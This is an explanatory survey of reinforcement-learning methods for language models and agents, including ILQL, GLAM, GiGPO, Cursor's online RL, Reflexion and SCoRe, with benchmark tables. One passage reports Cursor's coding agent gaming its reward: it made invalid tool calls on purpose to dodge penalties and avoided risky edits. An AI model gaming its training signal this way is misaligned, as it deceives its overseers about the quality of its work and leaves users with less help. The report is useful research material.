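In *LMRL Gym*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023), including two of ILQL's researchers, tested ILQL on a wider set of tasks. They also tested a simpler method, Monte Carlo values, which learns to predict an attempt's final reward from each of its tokens. Like single-step RL, this method improves on the data only once. They scored results on a scale where 0 is the worst possible result, 50 is the dataset's average and 100 is the best possible.

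| Task | Filtered fine-tuning | Monte Carlo values | ILQL | Online PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Wordle | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Chess endgames | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Selling a car | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

ILQL was best in the maze, where the same positions recur and it can join parts of different routes. The simpler method beat it in all three dialogue tasks, and in the car sale ILQL did worse than the average of its training data. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that full Q-learning is harder to scale to complex text. Losing in dialogue is a serious weakness, since dialogue was the main reason for developing ILQL.

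The number of texts that can precede a token is a bigger obstacle than the number of possible actions, which is a common explanation. Nearly every context is new, and the values must generalize to it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, argue that no network could evaluate every possible output of a language model. That is true of whole responses, but ILQL evaluates individual tokens, and its network produces a value for each of the 50,000 tokens in one pass.

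Long answers add to the problem. Each backup moves information by only one token and can add an error of its own. In one task in *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), token-level ILQL took more than ten days to converge, while fine-tuning on filtered data took less than one day. Discounting with γ = 0.99 also shrinks a reward at the end of a 500-token answer to less than 1% of its original size by the time it reaches the first token. Setting γ to 1 removes this shrinkage, but errors can still accumulate.

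Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* that value networks are trained with too little information. Valuing a half-finished solution requires knowing what a correct answer looks like and predicting what the model will write next. Yet each attempt supplies a single reward, which becomes the label for every token in it, whether that token was good or bad.

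DPO and GRPO are simpler than ILQL. They need no value function and produce an ordinary language model, whereas ILQL must run two networks for every token it generates. The rise of RLVR also weakened the case for offline learning, since there is less reason to depend on old attempts when new ones are easy to check.

### Longer steps and values inside the policy

ArCHer shortens the chain of backups by treating each turn of conversation as one action. A critic learns the value of each turn with Bellman backups, so in a conversation of 20 turns with 50 tokens each, a reward propagates back through 20 steps instead of 1,000. Within a turn, the language model learns by policy gradient, with the critic's advantage for that turn as the reward. Unlike ILQL, ArCHer retrains the language model and normally uses new conversations, but the critic keeps learning from all the old ones. Zhou and colleagues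 report that ArCHer needed about a hundredth as much interaction as methods like PPO, in tests with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

OREO, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) introduced, stays offline and trains the language model together with a value function. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, gives the condition that OREO tries to satisfy at every step:

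r + V(h′) − V(h) = κ log( π(a | h) / π_ref(a | h) ).

Here π_ref is the original model and κ is the weight of the KL penalty. If a token raises the estimated value from 0.5 to 0.7 and κ is 0.2, the log of the probability ratio must be 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, so the token should become e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as in the original model. The left-hand side is the token's advantage, so OREO trains ILQL's decoding rule, with β = 1/κ, into the model's weights. OREO needs no pairs of responses and did better than DPO on mathematics and on household tasks in a text-based simulator. Its value function can also guide a search for good solutions at test time. Many of the experiments used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

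Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, used the same relationship for online learning. A new Q function normally has no good starting point, whereas a policy can start from a pretrained language model. They therefore defined Q through the policy:

Q(h, a) = κ log( π(a | h) / π_b(a | h) ) + V(h).

Fitting Q to observed rewards now also updates the language model, so no separate policy loss is needed. Brown and colleagues proved that these updates match those of a modified PPO, so value learning and policy gradients are more closely related than they appear. In practice, the two methods earned similar rewards on summaries and dialogue. A language model judge preferred the Q-learning outputs, but the comparison used only 32 prompts per setting, so this evidence is weaker than the proof of equivalence.

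### Offline learning without values

Other researchers kept the fixed dataset but dropped the value function. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi et al., 2025) sampled eight solutions per problem once and trained on both correct and incorrect solutions. As in GRPO, penalizing incorrect solutions also penalizes the steps they share with correct ones. This effect can worsen until the model's accuracy collapses.

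Oh and colleagues address this by forecasting where training is heading, which they do by extending the change from the original model to the current one. If a wrong solution is about to become unlikely anyway, they reduce its penalty before it harms the shared steps. Qwen3-4B's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.8% to 51.8%, compared with 47.9% for DPO and 46.3% for the same offline method without the forecast. They also report accuracy close to GRPO's in a fraction of the computing time. But the gain depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.2 3B improved only from 29.6% to 30.9%.

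### A value function that reads other attempts

Manvi and colleagues returned to token-level values and supplied the missing information by giving the value function other attempts at the same problem, along with their rewards. If 8 of 31 other attempts succeeded, the value at the start of the current one should be about 0.26. The successful attempts also contain the answer, and the failures show where the model tends to go wrong. The policy never receives this material, so it does not learn to depend on it.

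The attempt being judged and its reward must stay hidden. When the researchers included them, the network could copy the reward, so the training loss fell to zero, but the network's token values did not correlate with those of the proper value function.

They trained the value function offline, on 32 attempts per problem by Qwen3-1.7B. Compared with an ordinary value function, it cut the average squared error in the middle third of a solution from 0.29 to 0.12. They then froze it and used it to train the policy with PPO on 1,024 new attempts. PPO has a setting, λ, that determines how much the advantage depends on later outcomes. At λ = 0, a token's advantage is just the change in estimated value, V(h′) − V(h), which *OPPO* (2026) also treats as the ideal measure of a token's contribution. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025:

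| PPO setting | Ordinary value function | Value function with other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99, more weight on later outcomes | 17.3% | 16.6% |
| λ = 0, change in value only | 11.5% | 29.3% |

The untrained model scored 9.5%, and GRPO reached 19.0%. When PPO relied entirely on learned values, it did worse with the ordinary value function and much better with the improved one, so inaccurate values seem to have been a large part of the problem. The comparison with GRPO is less even because the value function had also learned from the large offline dataset. The experiments covered only mathematics and one small model, and they did not test whether the value function stays accurate as the policy changes over many rounds.

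## GLAM: learning by acting in a text environment

ILQL learns from recorded conversations because collecting new ones requires people. In a simulated world, a model can make as many new attempts as computing resources allow. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) introduced GLAM (Grounded Language Models), a method that trains a language model by trial and error in a small world described in text.

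### BabyAI-Text

The world, BabyAI-Text, consists of rooms of 8 by 8 tiles that contain keys, balls, boxes and doors in six colors. The agent, or model acting in the environment, has six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle, which opens doors. It sees only part of the room, described in sentences that give each object's position, such as a yellow box "2 steps left and 1 step forward". Each episode has a goal, such as going to the green ball or putting the blue ball next to the red box, and eight irrelevant objects stand in the way.

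The reward is sparse, because the agent gets nothing until it reaches the goal. If it succeeds after N steps out of a maximum of H, the reward is

R = 1 − 0.9 N/H.

With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that succeeds after 20 steps gets a reward of 0.82, and one that succeeds after 80 gets 0.28. An agent that picks commands at random completes about 15% of the tasks, so even a poor policy sometimes gets a reward to learn from.

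### Scoring commands instead of writing them

A model that writes its own commands may write one that the world cannot execute. GLAM avoids this by having the model score the allowed commands. The prompt lists the commands, the goal, the last three observations and the last two commands. For each command a, made up of tokens w₁, w₂, …, the system multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens after the prompt x:

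P(a | x) = Πⱼ π(wⱼ | x, w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁).

It then rescales the six results so that they add up to 1, and draws a command at random from that distribution.

Suppose there are only two commands. "Drop" is one token with a probability of 0.3, and "go forward" is two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The product for "go forward" is 0.25, so after rescaling, "drop" has a 55% chance and "go forward" 45%. The longer command is less likely even though each of its tokens is more probable than "drop". For a command of five such tokens, the product would be 0.03, and "drop" would be about ten times as likely.

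Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, point out that GLAM's commands are similar in length, which limits this bias. Their own agent worked in a simulated kitchen with commands such as "pick up the tomato", so they had to correct for length. One correction divides a command's log-probability by its number of tokens. In the example, this gives "go forward" a score of 0.5 and a 62.5% chance of being chosen.

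Dividing by the number of tokens overcorrects when a word consists of several tokens. In the kitchen task, the model splits "chop" into "ch" and "op", and once it has produced "ch", "op" is almost certain. If the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.95, their product is 0.095, but the correction raises it to 0.31. Tan and colleagues therefore divide by the number of words, which leaves "chop" at 0.095. They found that this made training faster and more stable.

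GLAM updates the model with PPO. A small added network, the value head, uses the current observation to estimate the reward still to come. The advantage calculated from this estimate applies to a whole command, and the update changes all the model's weights. Carta and colleagues ran 32 copies of the world at once and collected 1,280 steps before each update. Scoring takes a lot of computation, because the model must evaluate 192 commands for one step in all 32 worlds.

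### Functional grounding

Carta and colleagues call their aim functional grounding, which means aligning a model's internal symbols with how an environment behaves so that the model can use them to reach goals there. For example, a language model's training text contains the phrase "1 step forward" many times, but in BabyAI-Text the model also has to learn that an object at that distance is already within reach, so the right command is "pick up" rather than "go forward".

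To test whether the model could learn a command's meaning from its effects, the researchers swapped the effects of "turn left" and "turn right". The model did worse at first, but then learned the task about as fast as it did with the normal commands.

This kind of learning differs from training on single answers, such as solutions to math problems, where the next state is always the existing text plus the token the model has just written. In BabyAI-Text, the next state depends on rules that the model doesn't know. Turning can bring new objects into view, and a ball can block the way forward. The model must therefore learn both what its commands do and which ones to choose, and each mistake changes the situation it faces next. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes single-answer tasks as a degenerate case of interaction,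 in which the environment gives no feedback.

### How fast the model learned

The main experiments trained Flan-T5, an open Google model with 780 million parameters, for 1.5 million steps on a mix of tasks. Its success rate reached 80% after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. A version that kept only the pretrained word embeddings was still below 20% at the end, as was DRRN, a much smaller agent designed for text games. Another agent, which received the room as a grid of numbers, reached almost 40%.

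Pretraining helped most when GLAM used the language model's own word scores to choose commands. On the task of going to an object, the researchers replaced word scoring with a new output layer that had one output per command, and the pretrained model then took about 250,000 steps to overtake versions without pretraining. A smaller Flan-T5, with 80 million parameters, also learned far less well.

The overall success rate of 89% makes the result look better than it was, because easy tasks end sooner and so make up more of the completed episodes. The model mastered going to objects and picking them up, but it succeeded in only 22% of tasks such as "pick up the blue ball then go to the red box", and in 17% when the instruction used "after" and gave the steps in reverse order. It never found a reliable way to open a locked door, which requires a key of the same color. If the five types of task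 had counted equally, a success rate of about 20% on one type would have limited the average to 84%.

### Where generalization failed

Carta and colleagues then tested the trained model on changed tasks without further training.

| Test | Trained model | Random commands |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks, unchanged | 89% | 15% |
| Objects renamed with unfamiliar nouns | 87% | 15% |
| Objects renamed with invented words | 88% | 15% |
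| New task: pick up one object, then another | 12% | 5% |
| Commands replaced by synonyms | 12% | 15% |
| Go to an object, commands in French | 15% | 30% |
| Go to an object, everything in French | 2% | 30% |

New object names hardly affected performance, because the model only has to match the name in the goal with the same name in the observation. But when "move ahead" replaced "go forward", and the other commands changed similarly, the model did no better than chance. Little of what it had learned about the original commands carried over to other words with the same meaning, which Carta and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the command vocabulary. In French, the model did far worse than chance, probably because it kept repeating an unhelpful command, while an agent that moves at random sometimes reaches the object.

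The GLAM paper also compared online learning with imitation on the task of going to an object, using 400,000 steps of data for each method. The online model succeeded in 82% of episodes, compared with 73% for a model that imitated a program that always succeeded. With invented object names, the online model scored 74% and the imitation model 63%. A third model, which imitated episodes from the online model, scored 69% with the original names and 70% with the invented ones.

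Exposure bias may explain why imitating the perfect program worked less well, since its episodes rarely show how to recover from a mistake. The evidence is modest, though, because the imitation results have margins of ±7 or 8 points, and PPO used each batch four times while imitation used its data once.

### Free-form actions and credit over many turns

Scoring every allowed command works for six commands but not for web searches or code edits, which can be almost any text. Current agents therefore write their actions as free text, as in RLEF, and have to learn to write valid ones. Their episodes are also longer. One in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, can take 50 turns and more than 20,000 tokens.

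The simplest approach treats the whole episode as one answer. *OpenWebRL* (2026) trains agents that browse the web using page information and screenshots. At the end, a set of rules or a judge model decides whether the agent succeeded. GRPO gives every token in every turn the same advantage, so a useless click in a successful episode gets as much credit as the decisive one.

ArCHer addresses this with a critic that values whole turns. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, found a way to compare turns without a critic. Their method, GiGPO, uses the fact that agents attempting the same task often return to the same state, such as a page of search results. It collects all the actions taken from that state and compares the discounted rewards that followed. The total advantage is

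A = A_episode + ω A_step,

where A_episode is the usual GRPO advantage, A_step compares actions from the same state, and ω is a weight.

Suppose an agent in an online shop clicks the wrong product, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it, which gives a reward of 1. In another attempt, it clicks "next page" from the same search results and fails. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the wrong click has a return of 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, the right click 0.95 and "next page" 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.60 gives step advantages of 0.25, 0.35 and −0.60. The order is correct, but the wrong click still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it.

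With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 72.8% with GRPO to 86.7%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the rate rose from 56.8% to 65.0%. GiGPO's comparisons depend on the exact same state recurring, which happens often in a small simulated house but rarely when an agent is editing a program.

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, went back to using a critic. In one training run of a search agent, they found that 89.5% of the variation in the critic's estimates was between turns rather than within them in the median episode. Their method therefore passes credit back turn by turn, as ArCHer does, then makes smaller adjustments for individual tokens. It outperformed strong alternatives on search, tool use and automation tasks.

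#### Software agents

Software engineering has become one of the main uses of online agent training. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* began with Qwen2.5-72B, which solved 11% of SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning on successful attempts raised this to 20%, and reinforcement learning over whole episodes raised it to 39%. These 2025 results separate the effect of fine-tuning on filtered attempts from the effect of online training, using a single base model.

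This training requires many working copies of real software. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that the developers of Qwen3-Coder ran 20,000 environments in parallel. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), automatic methods can now produce about a million software tasks with tests, in several programming languages.

### What training over many turns improves

An agent's success rate can rise because it makes better decisions or because it recovers better from bad ones. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, separated these two effects. They used Pass@(K,T), an existing extension of pass@k that gives the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds when each is limited to T turns. Their main experiments compared Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters before and after training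 with GRPO.

When the agents had many turns, the trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 128, unlike the models Yue and colleagues tested on single answers. Training may therefore be more able to add new abilities on long tasks.

The advantage disappeared when few turns were available. In response, Zhu and colleagues developed BudgetMix, a variant of the training. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate within eight attempts.

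| Task and turn limit | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, 25% of turns | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| Programming, all 10 turns | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| Grid navigation, 25% of turns | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| Grid navigation, all 70 turns | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| Tool use, 25% of turns | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| Tool use, all 24 turns | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
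| Database queries, 25% of turns | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
| Database queries, all 10 turns | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

Some navigation and tool-use tasks are impossible in so few turns, but that can't explain the programming result, since a good enough model could solve any of those problems with its first program.

Zhu and colleagues then put both versions of the 4-billion-parameter model in the same situations and sampled 16 next actions from each. They scored each program by the share of tests it passed, and each move on the grid by an exact calculation of how well the agent could still do after it. The trained model's actions were better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the navigation ones. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole episodes rose by 0.33 while the quality of single actions fell by 0.10.

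The trained model recovered from mistakes better than the original model. After the researchers introduced an error, it chose the better action in 67.3% of programming situations and 65.7% of navigation ones. It solved 38.5% of the programming tasks despite the error, compared with 22.9% for the original model.

A plausible reason is that the reward is the same whether the agent succeeds on the second turn or the tenth, so a careful first attempt earns no more than a careless one that the agent later repairs. GLAM's reward, by contrast, falls with every step. BudgetMix keeps the fixed reward but varies the turn limit at random between 10% and 100% of the maximum and tells the model how many turns remain. Across both model sizes and three training algorithms, it improved results by an average of 7.5 percentage points when the agent was allowed a quarter of the maximum turns, and by a small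 amount at the full limit.

Zhu and colleagues also examined how the trained model could solve new tasks without choosing better single actions. In command-line tasks, the original model assigned the trained model's actions almost as high a probability as its own, but whole successful episodes were far more probable under the trained model. The researchers suggest that training makes the model more reliable at combining ordinary actions into long sequences. These results fit the idea that RLVR produces new solutions by strengthening simple steps, but they are only weak evidence for it, because any model on average assigns its own output a higher probability than another model does, and the difference adds up over a long episode.

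### Invalid actions and loops

Agents can still get stuck even after training improves their recovery. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, found that an agent trained with GiGPO spent 45% of its steps in ALFWorld repeating an earlier action or getting an observation it had already seen. In one episode, an agent repeated an impossible action until it ran out of steps. In another, it went back and forth between the fridge and the microwave.

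Their remedy is a small penalty, one fortieth of the reward for success, whenever an observation exactly matches an earlier one in the same episode. The penalty also discourages impossible actions. If every failed action produces the same message, the first failure brings no penalty, but each later one does, even if a different action caused it.

Dupty and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, with and without the penalty, and tested both versions in familiar and unfamiliar homes.

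| Measure in ALFWorld | Familiar: without / with | Unfamiliar: without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a repeated observation | 59.3% / 37.0% | 61.8% / 36.6% |
| Impossible actions after the first, per episode | 9.9 / 4.7 | 10.1 / 5.1 |
| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 76.6% / 87.5% | 64.8% / 85.9% |

The version with the penalty also completed more tasks. After 300 training steps, it succeeded in 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.3% of WebShop tasks, well above the published GiGPO results. The two sets of results come from separate training runs, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference. When the researchers retrained GiGPO and tested both agents in unfamiliar homes, GiGPO scored 82.8% and their agent 94.5%.

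In WebShop, the penalty reduced repetition only from 43% to 41% of steps. Exact matching suits ALFWorld because its messages follow fixed templates, but it would miss repeated states that are described in different words. It could also penalize sensible behavior, such as rerunning a test after an edit and getting the same error.

### Learning from people who use a product

Simulations of a computer can be very accurate, much more so than simulations of the person using it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on the responses of its actual users. The company's 2025 account, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain), describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab.

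In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, and it learns when not to make one without a separate filter. The policy gradient needs attempts by the current model, so Cursor releases a new version to users for each round of training. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

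Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was mainly fewer unwanted suggestions. The account doesn't show whether the accepted code was better.

By March 2026, Cursor was using the same approach for Composer, its coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

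They also describe two ways the agent exploited the reward. The training system originally discarded episodes with invalid tool calls, so the agent learned to avoid negative rewards by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

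## Reflexion: written self-criticism without retraining

Cursor can retrain its agent every few hours because it controls the weights and has a steady supply of users. Most developers who build on a commercial model cannot change its weights, and they may have only a handful of attempts to learn from. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that suits this situation. It has three parts:

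1. The actor, a language model, attempts the task.
2. The evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. It can be an answer key, a hand-written rule, a set of unit tests or another language model.
3. If the attempt failed, a self-reflection model reads it, along with the result and any earlier notes, and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do differently.

The note goes into the actor's prompt for the next attempt. The memory usually holds only the last one to three notes, because models in 2023 could not read very long prompts. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

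Shinn and colleagues compare a note to a gradient, since both give a direction for improvement. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, whereas in a note the model can identify the step that failed. But everything in the note beyond that result comes from the model's own reading of the attempt, and that reading may be mistaken.

### A failed task and the note it produced

One ALFWorld task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent searched the drawers one by one, then reached desk 1, which held both a mug and a lamp. It took the mug but went to look for a lamp elsewhere. At desk 2, which had no lamp, it wrote that it had found one and tried twice to use it. Nothing happened, and the attempt at the task failed.

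The agent wrote in its note that it had failed because it looked for the mug before the lamp. It also wrote that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and turned on the lamp.

The diagnosis is doubtful, since the two objects were on the same desk and the order hardly mattered. The lamp's location was the useful part, but only because the second attempt took place in the same room. The agent learned to complete this task, but it may not have learned anything that would help it in another house.

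### Household tasks and questions

The ALFWorld agent used GPT-3 with ReAct, a prompting method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. The simulator reports when a task is complete but not when an attempt is going badly. Shinn and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions.

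Over 12 trials, the agent with notes completed 130 of 134 tasks (97%). An agent that also started over after each failure but wrote no notes scored about 22 percentage points lower and stopped improving after six or seven trials. Both had the same number of trials, so the gain did not come from extra attempts. A task counted as solved if any trial succeeded, as in pass@k, so the agent would not necessarily complete 97% of new tasks on its first attempt.

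HotPotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. On 100 of these questions, with the relevant text supplied, Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 68% to 80%. To isolate the effect of the written reflection, the researchers also tested an agent that saw its last attempt but wrote no reflection on it, and Reflexion scored 8 percentage points higher.

The method failed on WebShop, the simulated online shop. The researchers stopped after four trials because the agent was not improving and its notes were unhelpful. They concluded that Reflexion struggles when a task requires highly varied exploration. Reflexion also needs a capable model. StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, solved 26% of HumanEval with or without the method.

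### Tests that the model writes for itself

CodeRL's repair step uses example tests from the problem statement. For programming tasks, Reflexion has the model write up to six tests of its own, then revise its program until it passes them.

| Benchmark | GPT-4, one attempt | GPT-4 with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | 60.0% | 68.0% |
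| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode, 40 hard problems in Python | 7.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4 began at about the same level on two Python benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, but Reflexion raised its score on HumanEval and lowered it on MBPP. The quality of the tests the model wrote explains much of the difference. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, compared with 16.3% on MBPP. Reflexion stops revising a program as soon as it passes, so it cannot repair these errors. Even if every MBPP program had eventually passed, only about 84% would have been correct.

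False alarms were also common. Of the MBPP programs that failed the model's tests, 59% were correct. Shinn and colleagues consider this error less harmful, because the model may identify the test as wrong and leave the program alone.

Reflexion also reports results on the 50 Rust problems with parts of the method removed. Without notes, accuracy stayed at the original 60%. Without tests, it fell to 52%, because the model could not tell when to stop and damaged programs that already worked. Each difference is only four problems, but the results suggest that the notes helped only when the model had a way to check its work.

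### Self-Refine and the dispute over self-correction

*Self-Refine* (2023) removes the outside check. A single model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it, using a different prompt for each step. According to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), the loop stops after a set number of rounds or when the quality levels off. This can work for matters of style, such as making a reply more engaging, where the model can judge the result reasonably well.

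Reasoning is harder to judge. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that several reported gains had depended on answer keys. In Reflexion's HotPotQA experiments, for example, an answer key decided whether the model should try again, so a correct answer was never at risk. Huang and colleagues ran similar loops with and without the key:

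| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds with the key | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Using an answer key to reject wrong answers can produce large gains without any real correction. On CommonsenseQA's five-option questions, two rounds of guessing among the options not yet rejected would have fixed half of GPT-3.5's errors and raised its accuracy to 87.9%, close to the reported 89.7%. In one of Reflexion's own examples, the question is which of two musicians has been in more bands. After its first answer was rejected, the model counted seven bands for each musician and picked the other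 one, which was correct.

Without a key, the model has to avoid spoiling its correct answers. If its initial accuracy is a, and it fixes a share f of its wrong answers but spoils a share b of its correct ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a) f − a b.

A model that starts at 95% accuracy and fixes half of its errors gets worse overall if it also changes more than 2.6% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

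Huang and colleagues also found that some of Self-Refine's gains came from a poor first prompt. One task asked the model to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not make clear that the model had to use all of them. Self-Refine raised coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first prompt, a newer model covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

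Letting several copies of a model debate did not solve the problem either. On GSM8K, two rounds of debate with nine responses reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%.

These objections apply strongly to HotPotQA but less to Reflexion's other results. A household agent can often observe whether it has completed a task, and the model wrote its own tests for the HumanEval loop without access to the official ones. The dispute also concerns models from 2023, and models since trained with RLVR, such as R1-Zero, have learned to check their work within a single answer.

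### Tools, and training for self-correction

Huang and colleagues recommend feedback from outside the model, such as the results of running code, a calculator or a search engine. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) agrees that such feedback breaks the circularity of self-criticism, in which a model judges its work with the same blind spots it had when writing it. The survey adds that even when an error message is correct, the model may misjudge what caused the error. The Llama models had similar trouble with test results before RLEF training.

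Training can also improve correction when no outside feedback is available. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced SCoRe, which gives a model two attempts at each problem. Before the second attempt, the model is told only that there might be an error. The answer key is used only during training, to assign rewards.

The obvious approach, fine-tuning on successful corrections, did not work well. On 500 MATH problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave these results:

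| Training | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| None, with Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% |
| STaR on successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| The same, plus correct answers left correct | 53.6% | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

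Kumar and colleagues identified two causes. The model trained on pairs became better at correcting the original model's mistakes but worse at correcting its own, a form of exposure bias. Fine-tuned models also learned to change almost nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts also teaches this habit, because a model can earn full reward on the training problems by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

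SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt, while a strong KL penalty keeps first attempts close to the original model's, so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus

α (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, fixing a wrong answer earns an extra 2 and spoiling a correct one costs 2.

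A wrong answer followed by a right one receives a total reward of 1 + α, while two right answers receive 2. When α is above 1, a model could therefore get more reward by answering wrongly first, even if it could have answered correctly. There is no sign that this happened, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

SCoRe's second attempts beat its first by 4.4 points on MATH. On HumanEval, they raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, a gain of 20 problems. The practical benefit on MATH is smaller than it looks, because training on single attempts reached 61.8% with one answer instead of two. However, when Kumar and colleagues allowed 32 answers per problem, a majority vote gained 10.5 points if half were used for corrections, compared with 7.4 if all 32 were independent. They trained only one round of correction, so it is unclear whether a third attempt would help.

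### GEPA: one prompt for many tasks

Reflexion's notes and SCoRe's corrections apply to the problem the model is working on, while later systems look for lessons that also help with new problems. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple prompt and improves it over many rounds. In each round, the system runs a prompt on a few training tasks and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors. A language model reads these and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to a pool of prompts.

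GEPA keeps the prompts that score best on at least one validation task and picks one at random to build on, favoring those that lead on more tasks. This lets it build on a prompt that solves an unusual problem even if that prompt's average score is low. On four benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score from 48.8% to 61.3% with this method, compared with 54.9% when it always built on the prompt with the highest average.

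In one task, a system searches for a document, summarizes it and then writes a second search query. The initial prompt only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's final prompt includes an instruction to look for what the first document left out. For example, if that document gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the model should search for the region.

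#### Comparison with weight training

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, most of them to validate prompts.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, with search | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% |
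| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% |

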